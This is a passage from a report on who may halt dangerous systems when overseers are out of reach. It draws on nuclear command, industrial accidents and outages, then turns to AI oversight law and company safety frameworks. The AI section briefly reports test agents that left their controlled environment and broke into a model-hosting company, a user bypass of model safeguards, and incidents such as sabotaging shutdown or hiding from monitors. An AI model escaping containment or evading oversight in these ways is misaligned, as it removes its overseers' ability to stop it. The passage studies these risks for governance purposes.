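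The evidence is better for a different check, the officer assigned to guard each nuclear torpedo. According to Stricker, this officer slept beside the torpedo and was the only person with the keys to load it. On another of the submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov wanted to impress the political officer, so he ordered his torpedoes prepared. Burr and Blanton report that the officer guarding the nuclear one warned him that he couldn't arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it. If such officers would have kept to that rule, a captain needed at least one other person's cooperation, and the torpedo would have stayed unarmed while Moscow was silent. But the rule contradicts the instructions that Ketov remembered, so a captain and a torpedo officer might have disagreed in a crisis about what they were allowed to do.

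If the three-officer rule existed, B-59 is a case of a quorum that worked while cut off from its superiors. If it didn't, Arkhipov succeeded through his rank, his calm and his view from the tower, and he was aboard only because the brigade's staff was travelling on that boat. A designer can copy a rule but can't count on having such a person aboard. A vote also wouldn't have protected against an accident with the torpedo among exhausted men and failing machines, which Orlov thought was the greater danger. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that bad communications and broken equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis.

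### Keeping people in the launch decision

Podvig's 2025 study describes some lesser-known false alarms. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. On 13 January 1978, during a high official's visit to a radar site, the commander ran a training programme without telling anyone, and it sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to the General Staff. A higher command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

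Podvig also argues that the most famous case was less dangerous than its reputation suggests. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated several missile launches from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Podvig thinks the higher command centres would probably have reached the same conclusion without Petrov, and that at worst the leaders would have issued the preliminary command and then waited for explosions.

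Podvig gives two reasons why operators dismissed such alarms, and both correspond to numbers in the calculation above. They expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, so they started from a low chance of attack. They also knew that their equipment was unreliable, so an alarm was weak evidence of an attack. The first reason disappears in a severe crisis, and better sensors weaken the second. The operators' scepticism is also a problem for a government, which has to wonder how many centres would ignore a real order if 29 out of 30 ignore a false one.

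Russia's published doctrine has meanwhile moved towards faster decisions. The 2020 version allows a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, before anything has exploded, and in 2024 the government extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the actual procedures have changed less than the text, because Russia's geography still leaves its leaders very little time after a warning. If the procedures did follow the text, Russia would no longer wait for an explosion, which was its best check on whether a warning came from a real attack or a broken instrument.

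China appears to accept a slower response. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham wrote in 2025 that if communications fail, teams from the central command can carry launch orders to the missile forces in person. The missiles stay where they are until a team arrives, and its arrival is much harder to confuse with a technical fault than a dead line is. Teams can't reach a submarine on patrol, however, and Cunningham writes that pre-delegation of launch authority to submarine commanders "cannot be ruled out".

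In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That excludes the automatic version of Perimeter but still allows a system in which three officers in a bunker have orders to launch when the lights on a panel come on. The agreement also doesn't specify which humans should decide once the two presidents are out of reach.

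## Accidents in which people who could act were cut off

No country has had to carry out its wartime plans for nuclear forces that have lost their leaders. But people in dangerous industries have lost contact during emergencies, and official inquiries have used recordings, logs and testimony to work out what they did next. Some waited for orders, some acted alone, and one secretly disobeyed.

### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

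Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to two other producing platforms, Claymore and Tartan, and to MCP-01, a platform that handled gas on its way to Scotland. Occidental ran Piper and Claymore, and Texaco ran Tartan. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper and started a fire. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, the Tartan gas pipeline ruptured at about 22:20, the MCP-01 gas pipeline at 22:50 and the Claymore gas pipeline at 23:20. The disaster killed 167 men.

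The first explosions cut Piper's communications with the other platforms. The crews on Claymore and Tartan could see Piper burning but kept producing. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that they didn't feel empowered to shut down without instructions from shore, although according to BTW Media, the operators of the connected platforms controlled production and shutdown on their own installations, and Piper's manager had no direct control over them. Claymore's manager kept exporting oil while consulting Occidental's staff in Aberdeen, who couldn't see the fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the managers of both platforms were ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs.

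An earlier shutdown would have affected the oil and the gas differently. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large amount of gas already in the three pipelines. Closing a valve on Tartan would have stopped more gas from entering its pipeline, but the gas inside would still have escaped when the pipe burst. To prevent that, the other platforms would have had to burn off the gas first, and according to the blog moonmetrix, they almost certainly could not have burned off enough in time to make a difference.

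Stopping the oil probably would have helped, according to the same blog. Oil from Claymore and Tartan joined Piper's at a junction on the way to a terminal in Orkney. While the two platforms kept pumping, they maintained the pressure in the shared line, which could push oil back towards the fire on Piper and add to the heat on the gas pipes. But the first gas line burst only 20 minutes after the first explosion, so only a shutdown within minutes could have delayed that rupture. A manager who spent those minutes trying to reach Piper or Aberdeen used up most of the time in which the decision mattered.

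If the companies had agreed beforehand that a platform would stop exporting oil whenever a connected platform was visibly on fire and no one there answered, the managers could have stopped exports without asking permission or knowing why no one answered. A false alarm would have meant a few hours of lost production.

Piper's fire pumps also had a dangerous default. The diesel pumps were kept on manual control during diving work, so they wouldn't start by themselves. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports that this practice was unique to Piper and continued despite a recommendation to change it. In a fire that cut people off from the pumps, nobody could start them. Even automatic pumps might not have saved the platform, because scale had blocked many of the water-spray nozzles.

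Most of the dead were in the living quarters, where, under the emergency plan, the crew were to gather and wait for helicopters. Smoke and fire prevented the helicopters from landing. About 62 men escaped, mainly by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping into the sea, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Their survival doesn't prove that the men in the living quarters would have lived if they had left, since some of those who escaped had been working closer to the water. But no order to abandon the living quarters came, and by the time that was clear, the men waiting for one had no way out.

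### A warning that could not reach Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic centre in Zurich was controlling both planes. About two minutes before the collision, an automatic radar warning alerted staff at the German centre in Karlsruhe. They tried to call Zurich but couldn't get through. The main telephone system was out of service for maintenance, and the Zurich controller had only a backup line, Swissinfo reported. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died.

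Zurich had two controllers on duty, but one had gone to rest. The other was handling two workstations and had been trying to telephone a nearby airport about a third aircraft. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, found that the Swiss company had tolerated this arrangement for years when traffic was light at night. Quiet nights also suited maintenance, and technicians were working on the radar system and the telephones. Light traffic was therefore the reason the centre was without its second controller, its normal telephones and some of its radar functions at the same time.

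The last minute went as follows, in universal time, which was two hours behind local time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | A collision avoidance system on the Boeing warns its crew of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The system tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports to Zurich that it is descending on the system's advice |
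| 21:35:32 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

If a call from Karlsruhe had gone through at once, the controller would have had about one more minute. That would probably have been enough, because the planes were still far apart. The Karlsruhe staff knew about the danger but had no authority over either aircraft, and the controller who had that authority had not noticed the danger.

The collision avoidance system, TCAS, was supposed to make this less important by coordinating directly between two aircraft which one climbs and which one descends. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's, so both planes descended. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev had descended roughly 1,100 feet by the time they collided. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. The planes would also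 have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

The BFU found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the systemic causes. The Tupolev's crew had not followed TCAS, but the rules hadn't made it clear enough that TCAS took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Swiss company Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

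Any oversight panel that gives local staff emergency powers faces this problem. If the staff can stop a system on their own but a distant superior can still send orders, everyone needs to know beforehand whose decision counts. Otherwise a connection that works for only part of an emergency may do more harm than one that fails completely.

### Fukushima and the order to stop the water

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the plant manager could talk to his superiors, but they didn't have the facts he had. An earthquake and tsunami had cut the plant's power, and its reactors were overheating. On the afternoon of 12 March, hydrogen exploded in the building around reactor 1. Fresh water had run short, and at 19:04 workers began pumping seawater into the reactor with fire engines.

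Soon afterwards Ichiro Takekuro, a senior representative of the plant's owner, TEPCO, telephoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, from the prime minister's office in Tokyo. He told Yoshida to stop injecting seawater because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Officials there were discussing whether seawater could restart a nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's headquarters agreed that Yoshida should stop. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give, then gave it loudly enough for headquarters to hear over the video link. The pumping continued. The government gave its approval later that evening, and TEPCO announced that injection had resumed. The public learned in May that it had never stopped.

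Yoshida had a clear order from people entitled to give it, so he was wrong if cut-off staff should wait for instructions. But stopping the water by mistake would have been much worse than continuing by mistake. Seawater would ruin a reactor that was already badly damaged, while stopping the water might speed up the melting of the fuel, which nobody could reverse. Yoshida could also stop the pumps at any moment if Tokyo produced evidence of a chain reaction. The National Diet's independent commission (2012) criticised the prime minister's office for disrupting the chain of command by intervening directly.

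Yoshida's disobedience may have made little physical difference. TEPCO later concluded that some of the water from the fire engines had flowed into other pipes on the way to the reactors, and other researchers estimated that very little reached the core of reactor 1 in the first days. He couldn't have known this, so it doesn't count against his judgement, but the outcome can't prove him right either. His method also left his superiors believing for about an hour that the reactor was getting no water, and any decision they made about evacuation or equipment would have rested on that belief.

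A second decision at the same plant, hours later, turned out badly. At 02:42 on 13 March, operators at reactor 3 switched off an emergency cooling pump because they feared it would break. They expected to replace it with a pump that worked only at low pressure, but they couldn't open the valves to lower the pressure, and the first pump wouldn't restart. They had consulted only a few colleagues, and Yoshida learned of the shutdown about an hour afterwards. The reactor received no water for six hours and 43 minutes, until 09:25. The government's investigators criticised the operators for turning the pump off before making sure that the alternative worked.

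In both cases the people closest to the reactor acted without their superiors' agreement. Yoshida kept something running that he could stop later, but the operators of reactor 3 couldn't restart what they had stopped. Whether an action can be undone is a better guide than seniority or distance from the reactor. When people can't get a decision in time, they should prefer the action that leaves the most choices open, which isn't always stopping, and tell somebody as soon as they can.

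### Networks that shut out their own repairers

Companies that run communication networks usually repair them through those same networks, so a bad enough fault cuts engineers off from the tools they need to fix it. The engineers still have full authority and may all agree on what to do, but their commands don't reach the equipment.

Early on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, were upgrading its network when they removed a filter that limited how much routing information certain machines passed on. The information flooded the routers at the centre of the network and crashed them. More than 12 million customers lost their mobile or internet service, most of them for about a day. Many couldn't reach emergency services because their phones stayed connected to Rogers masts, which were still transmitting, instead of switching to another company's network.

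Rogers' engineers managed the routers over the network that had failed. They also used Rogers phones to talk to one another, so the company had to give staff SIM cards from its competitors. According to a review by the consultants Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator, the engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause, largely because they couldn't access the records on the failed machines. Rogers has since built a separate network for managing its equipment.

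The same review found a weakness in how Rogers approved the change. The upgrade had seven phases, and the company first rated it as high risk. After the early phases went well, an automatic procedure changed the rating to low, so the sixth phase, which failed, received less scrutiny. Five successful phases are weak evidence that a sixth will succeed when it does something different. A panel that relaxes its threshold after every uneventful approval could make the same mistake.

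Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours. According to the company, it began when a maintenance command meant only to measure capacity disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A program designed to block dangerous commands failed to stop this one because of a bug.

An automatic response to lost contact then made the failure much worse. Facebook has smaller sites around the world that tell people's devices where to find its services. If one of these sites can't reach the data centres, it treats its own connection as faulty and withdraws from the internet, so that users go to a healthy site instead. This is sensible when only one site is cut off, but on 4 October every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew. Common-cause failures like this also defeat large quorums.

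Facebook's engineers lost remote access and many of their internal tools. The company sent people to the data centres, where strong physical security slowed them down. Santosh Janardhan, the executive who wrote the account, thought better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is again a trade-off between the risk of unauthorised action and the risk of lockout. His choice is reasonable for a social network, but it would be less reasonable for a system that does more damage every hour its overseers cannot reach it.

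An outage can lock out a company's customers as well as its staff. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Some customers wanted to route their sites around Cloudflare until it recovered, as they were entitled to do. But the login page for its control panel depended on one of the services that had failed, so most of those who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings.

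A backup channel prevents this only if it doesn't depend on the main network. A company can check this at little expense by disconnecting the main network during an exercise and seeing whether its staff can still shut something down.

### Giving the power to stop to people on the spot

If distant overseers may be out of reach, the obvious remedy is to let someone nearby stop the system alone. Railways did this long before radio. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of stopping powers, describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. If a train stopped on the line, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A following train would set them off, and its driver had to stop, then proceed with caution. The driver didn't need to know who had laid the charges or why. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat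 its absence as a danger signal.

Giving people this power doesn't mean that they will use it. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, everyone who needed to talk was standing in the same place, and company policy allowed any individual to stop unsafe work. U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) gives the sequence of events on 6 August 2012:

1. At about 15:50 an operator found oil dripping from an overhead pipe at around 40 drips a minute. The pipe had no valve that could isolate it from the rest of the unit, so the only way to stop the flow was to shut the unit down.
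2. Supervisors decided that the leak was serious but didn't justify a shutdown. Inspectors told them that the pipe should last until 2016. At about 17:00 the shift leader reduced the flow.
3. About 40 people eventually gathered. They decided to strip off the pipe's insulation to find the hole while hot oil was still running through it.
4. Vapour came out, and some of the insulation caught fire. Firefighters put it out and the group continued trying to remove the rest.
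5. About two hours after the operator had found the leak, the pipe burst. A vapour cloud engulfed the workers and ignited. All of them survived, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

The Board found that two hours would have been enough for an emergency shutdown, or at least to get the liquid out of the pipe. Several people had been uneasy. One said that the unit should be shut down, then walked away to let the head operator decide. Another questioned the job but gave up after hearing that it was an emergency. This employee told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

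Chevron had some warning that this might happen. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 95% said people should stop any unsafe activity they saw, but only 68% said they would do so. By 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get them into trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. Among managers and engineers, the share willing to stop anyone's unsafe work fell from 77% to 64%. The Board also cites a study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who said they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. These figures all come from questionnaires, and people may be less likely to step in during a real dispute with a supervisor than they expect.

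The Board's main proposal was to rely less on individual courage. If a company decides in advance which leaks require a shutdown, the people at the scene need only check whether the leak meets the conditions. Chevron wrote such a protocol after the fire, and it would require the unit to shut down for a similar leak. Preset conditions also help people who are out of contact, because the organisation has already agreed to the shutdown. But somebody must foresee the right conditions. At Richmond, a rule that depended only on whether the workers could isolate the pipe would have worked, but one that depended on the cause of the leak would have failed because they misjudged the cause.

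California changed its law in response to the fire. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, in force since October 2017, requires refineries to guarantee three powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit.
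- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

The refinery's written procedures must also state which conditions require an emergency shutdown. SB 966, a bill before the California Legislature, proposed the same three powers with a deadline of April 2027.

The rule is narrower than both Chevron's old policy, which on paper let anyone stop work, and the authority that American offshore crews have. It lets workers formally recommend a shutdown and makes clear that the operator can shut down a unit without a manager's approval. But it guarantees that power to only one person at a time. If a fire separates the operator from the controls, everyone else may recommend a shutdown and refuse to work, but the unit keeps running unless the refinery has named a deputy.

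### The cost of stopping too easily

Legislators had a reason not to give the shutdown power to everyone. Perez explains that a running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals in balance, and an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators have to bring the plant down in a set order. A shutdown with an unforeseen effect contributed to the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer had set too few hand brakes on an oil train parked on a slope, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed, but they didn't know it was supplying the brakes. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

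Other needless stops only cause delays. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. That is about 19 minutes each, which is worth accepting if the same alarms save even a few lives. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

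A case in the Boston area suggests that publicity can make bystanders quicker to use emergency controls. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign cost far less than a new escalator, though two incidents are too few to establish that it caused the faster response.

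Railways have tried to reduce needless stops by making the passenger alarm a request. On modern British trains, pulling it at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This lets the driver avoid stopping a burning train in a tunnel, but it leaves passengers dependent on a response. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers left a train by themselves after another alarm. The alarms worked on both occasions, but nobody told the passengers so. A system that turns a stop into a request needs to acknowledge the request at once, or people will act on their own.

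### The occasions that nobody investigates

Inquiries study disasters, so they rarely examine the nights when a controller worked alone and nothing happened, or the times when a manager waited for instructions that turned out to be right. Nearly every case above therefore makes waiting look foolish, and would do so even if waiting were usually better.

The Richmond refinery provides a rare example of the missing cases. In April 2010, another pipe there began to leak hot jet fuel. Operators raised serious concerns, but the unit ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse and the refinery shut the unit down and repaired the pipe. The Chemical Safety Board cites this as evidence that the refinery had come to accept dangerous leaks, which is probably right. But it also gave the people there in 2012 an example of a unit running with a leak for two days without a disaster.

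Whether cut-off staff should stop a system depends on how often similar warnings turn out to be serious. In a hypothetical case where a needless shutdown costs $5 million and a rupture costs $500 million, shutting down is worthwhile if more than one leak in 100 would otherwise end in a rupture. This assumes that a shutdown always prevents the rupture and causes no harm of its own. An inquiry into a rupture can estimate its cost well, but not how often similar leaks lead to ruptures, because it starts from a leak that did.

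Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Überlingen investigators knew which two aircraft on the controller's screens would collide. Inquiries still provide strong evidence about mechanisms, such as a telephone system with no working backup or a manager who thought he needed permission, but only weak evidence about how often a local stop would help.

California's rule may eventually produce better evidence, because it requires refineries to document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown that operators order for safety. Researchers could then compare how many leaks turned out to be serious when operators shut down and when they refused. The records would still omit doubts that workers never voiced.

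## Who must agree to release or stop an AI system

California's refinery rule identifies the operator who may order a shutdown, but most AI rules in late 2026 are less specific. Lawmakers and companies have more often set out who approves a release than who can halt a model already in service, and they have rarely said what happens when a decision-maker can't be reached.

### Two people to confirm a match

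Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets an oversight quorum for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

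Any two qualified people can approve acting on a match, so the organisation doesn't need named deputies if it trains enough staff. If only one is on duty, nobody may act on the match. This default protects travellers from wrongful arrest, though it may also let a dangerous person leave the station. Officers can still act on other evidence.

The protection depends on the word "separately". As with the nurses' double-checks, a second person who simply accepts the first's answer adds nothing.

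Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule, allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. A log can prove that two people confirmed a match, but not that the second person decided before seeing the first person's verdict.

The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so governments could use this exception to remove much of the rule's effect.

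Nobody has to follow this rule yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed its requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date should apply here because the Act lists remote identification as a high-risk use in its own right, not as part of another regulated product.

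Another part of the Act deals with an approver who can't answer in time. Police who want to use a system to identify people in public places in real time need permission from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they may start without permission, provided they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. The time limit applies only to the request, so the system could run for longer while a court deliberates.

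### Who may press the stop button

Article 14(4)(e) requires the makers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. The article sets no minimum number of overseers for this, so one person can be enough to stop a system, although two are needed to act on a biometric match. Safety engineers use the same asymmetry for dangerous machines. The stop requirement is subject to the same delay as the two-person rule.

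Staff of the organisation using the system may press the stop button, but public authorities may not, as Perez points out in a legal study of stopping powers that also covers AI. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act separately obliges that organisation to suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act doesn't settle who inside the organisation may order the suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. A hospital could assign one overseer to each shift and no deputy. If that overseer fell ill, there might be nobody present with the authority to press the button.

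Public authorities can intervene, but more slowly. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, a national authority can give the company up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model. Three weeks may be reasonable for a labelling fault, but by then the invented company's model would have copied every customer's files.

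South Korea and Vietnam have spread the power to stop a running system more widely. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the company has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this could work in an emergency, because no dedicated organisation supports it. The arrangement does protect against lockout, because any agency head can act alone, even if others are away. However, each agency head may wait for another to act.

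In Vietnam, companies must take technical measures after a serious incident, which can include suspending the system. Government agencies can also require a suspension when necessary, without first showing that the company failed to act. Officials can therefore step in if the company's managers are slow or absent, but they would still need someone with access to the computers to carry out the order.

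### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States had no comparable law in June 2026, when its government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models at short notice. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected infrastructure companies and cyberdefense specialists.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

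The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic complied, though it argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the bypass, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

Stopping the models thus took hours, and fully restoring them took 19 days. If the danger is real, stopping should be faster than restoring. The case also shows that a large AI company can take a model out of service quickly when an authority it recognises tells it to. But conditions were favourable, because somebody at Anthropic was there to receive the order, the company was willing to comply, and it controlled access to the models. If it had published the models for anyone to download, no order could have recalled the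 copies.

The order was also a poor fit for the problem. It was an export-control measure, and because the government has published neither its text nor its exact legal basis, outsiders can't tell which officials had to agree. Anthropic could comply only by stopping far more than the government had asked for. A narrower response might have been worse in one respect, because the models would have kept running for Americans while Anthropic's foreign employees, who could have included people who monitored the models or repaired their safeguards, lost access.

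### The AI Kill Switch bill

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill to create a power designed for such cases. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

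The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies with the largest AI systems to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any of these steps. The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and "in consultation with" the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

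The wording requires the secretary to consult the other two officials. It contains no emergency exception, names no deputy for either of them, and sets no time after which the secretary may proceed without an answer. The secretary doesn't need their consent, however, so the threshold is one and neither of them has a veto.

If the intelligence director were on a long flight, lawyers could read the bill strictly, so that the secretary couldn't issue a valid order until the plane landed, or loosely, so that a call to the director's office or a message and a short wait would count as consultation. A company that wanted to keep its model running would argue for the strict reading, and the bill would give it 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Congress could settle the point in one sentence, much less than the House wrote to deal with its own missing members. For instance,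 the bill could let the secretary act after trying for an hour to reach both officials, and consult them afterwards.

The bill does specify what happens if the secretary doesn't respond once an order exists. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. A dangerous model would therefore stay off even if the department stopped responding, but a harmless model that hospitals relied on would stay off too. The department would, however, have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the detailed rules.

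Other parts of the process are slow for an emergency power. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The secretary could act only after determining that an incident had occurred, so strong evidence of an imminent one wouldn't be enough. The bill also doesn't specify how many hours a company would have to carry out a shutdown, though defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

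The bill probably would not have covered either of the two cases its sponsors cite. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Unless the department treated a company's successive models as one technology, every new model would be exempt in the year of its release. A way for users to bypass safeguards also isn't clearly one of the bill's listed incidents, which include sabotage of a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

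In the other case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and that this one began inside a test with an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because it requires a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. Even so, the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not yet offered this model to anyone. The bill lets the secretary widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by regulation, but not the definition of an incident.

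### What the companies' own rules require

Without such a law, the decision to release a model in the United States rests mainly with its developer. In September 2026 the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends four layers of control, from internal checks up to a board committee. Perez notes that the accord has no provision for halting a system. The companies' published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks contain more detailed rules and are also largely voluntary.

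Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to a quorum. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. Every three to six months the company publishes a report on the risks of its models, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, must both approve. The two decide on any release or development plans that follow from the report. The officer is also responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy particular models.

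This is a two-of-two rule, so each of them has a veto. The policy's governance section names no deputy and sets no deadline for either to answer. If one can't be reached, the approval has to wait, which is a safe default for a new model. But the two approvals may be less independent than they look, because the officer works for the company the other approver runs.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger competitors' models already create. This requirement makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on an argument that a company under commercial pressure might find too convenient. The policy doesn't specify how many directors or trustees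 must agree.

It also provides for misconduct by the scaling officer, but not for the officer's absence. Employees can report suspected breaches to someone other than the officer, and complaints about the officer's conduct must be able to reach a board member. A similar sentence naming someone to give approvals when the officer is away would close the gap.

At OpenAI, one person can approve a release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject its recommendations. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This version dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

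A committee of OpenAI's board oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). When the company announced the committee's powers in September 2024, it said that the committee and the full board could delay a release over safety concerns. Because the committee can object but doesn't have to approve, the chief executive's approval stands if the committee can't meet. Minuteman crews who lose their links to the missiles are in a similar position, because their silence lets another crew's vote take effect. By contrast, a release that needs the approval of Anthropic's trustees under the policy is delayed if they can't meet.

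Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, is less explicit about who must agree. Perez reports that the framework's only response to an unacceptable risk is to withhold the release, which the company decides before deployment. An earlier version, from February 2025, left the approval of safety plans to internal councils and did not specify how many votes were needed.

According to Perez, none of the three frameworks has a procedure for stopping a model already in service. Microsoft's 2022 standard for its AI products goes a little further by asking developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long the rollback would take to reach every user, but it doesn't require them to build a way to interrupt the system.

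The companies have made more commitments about pausing development or new releases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its current commitments to delay depend largely on what competitors do, although it can still pause whenever it chooses.

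Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back a release needs no quorum, because the model stays unreleased if any required approver withholds approval. Such a pause does not stop models that customers are already using.

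A commitment to halt can also be narrower than it sounds. In its framework, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It continued developing Astra, but moved the model to isolated test environments and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security controls.

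The June withdrawal suggests that a company can halt a model without a published halt procedure. Companies may have private instructions for the engineers on duty, but outsiders can't check whether those instructions let one engineer halt a model at night or require a call to an executive who may be asleep.

### Two people to open the weights

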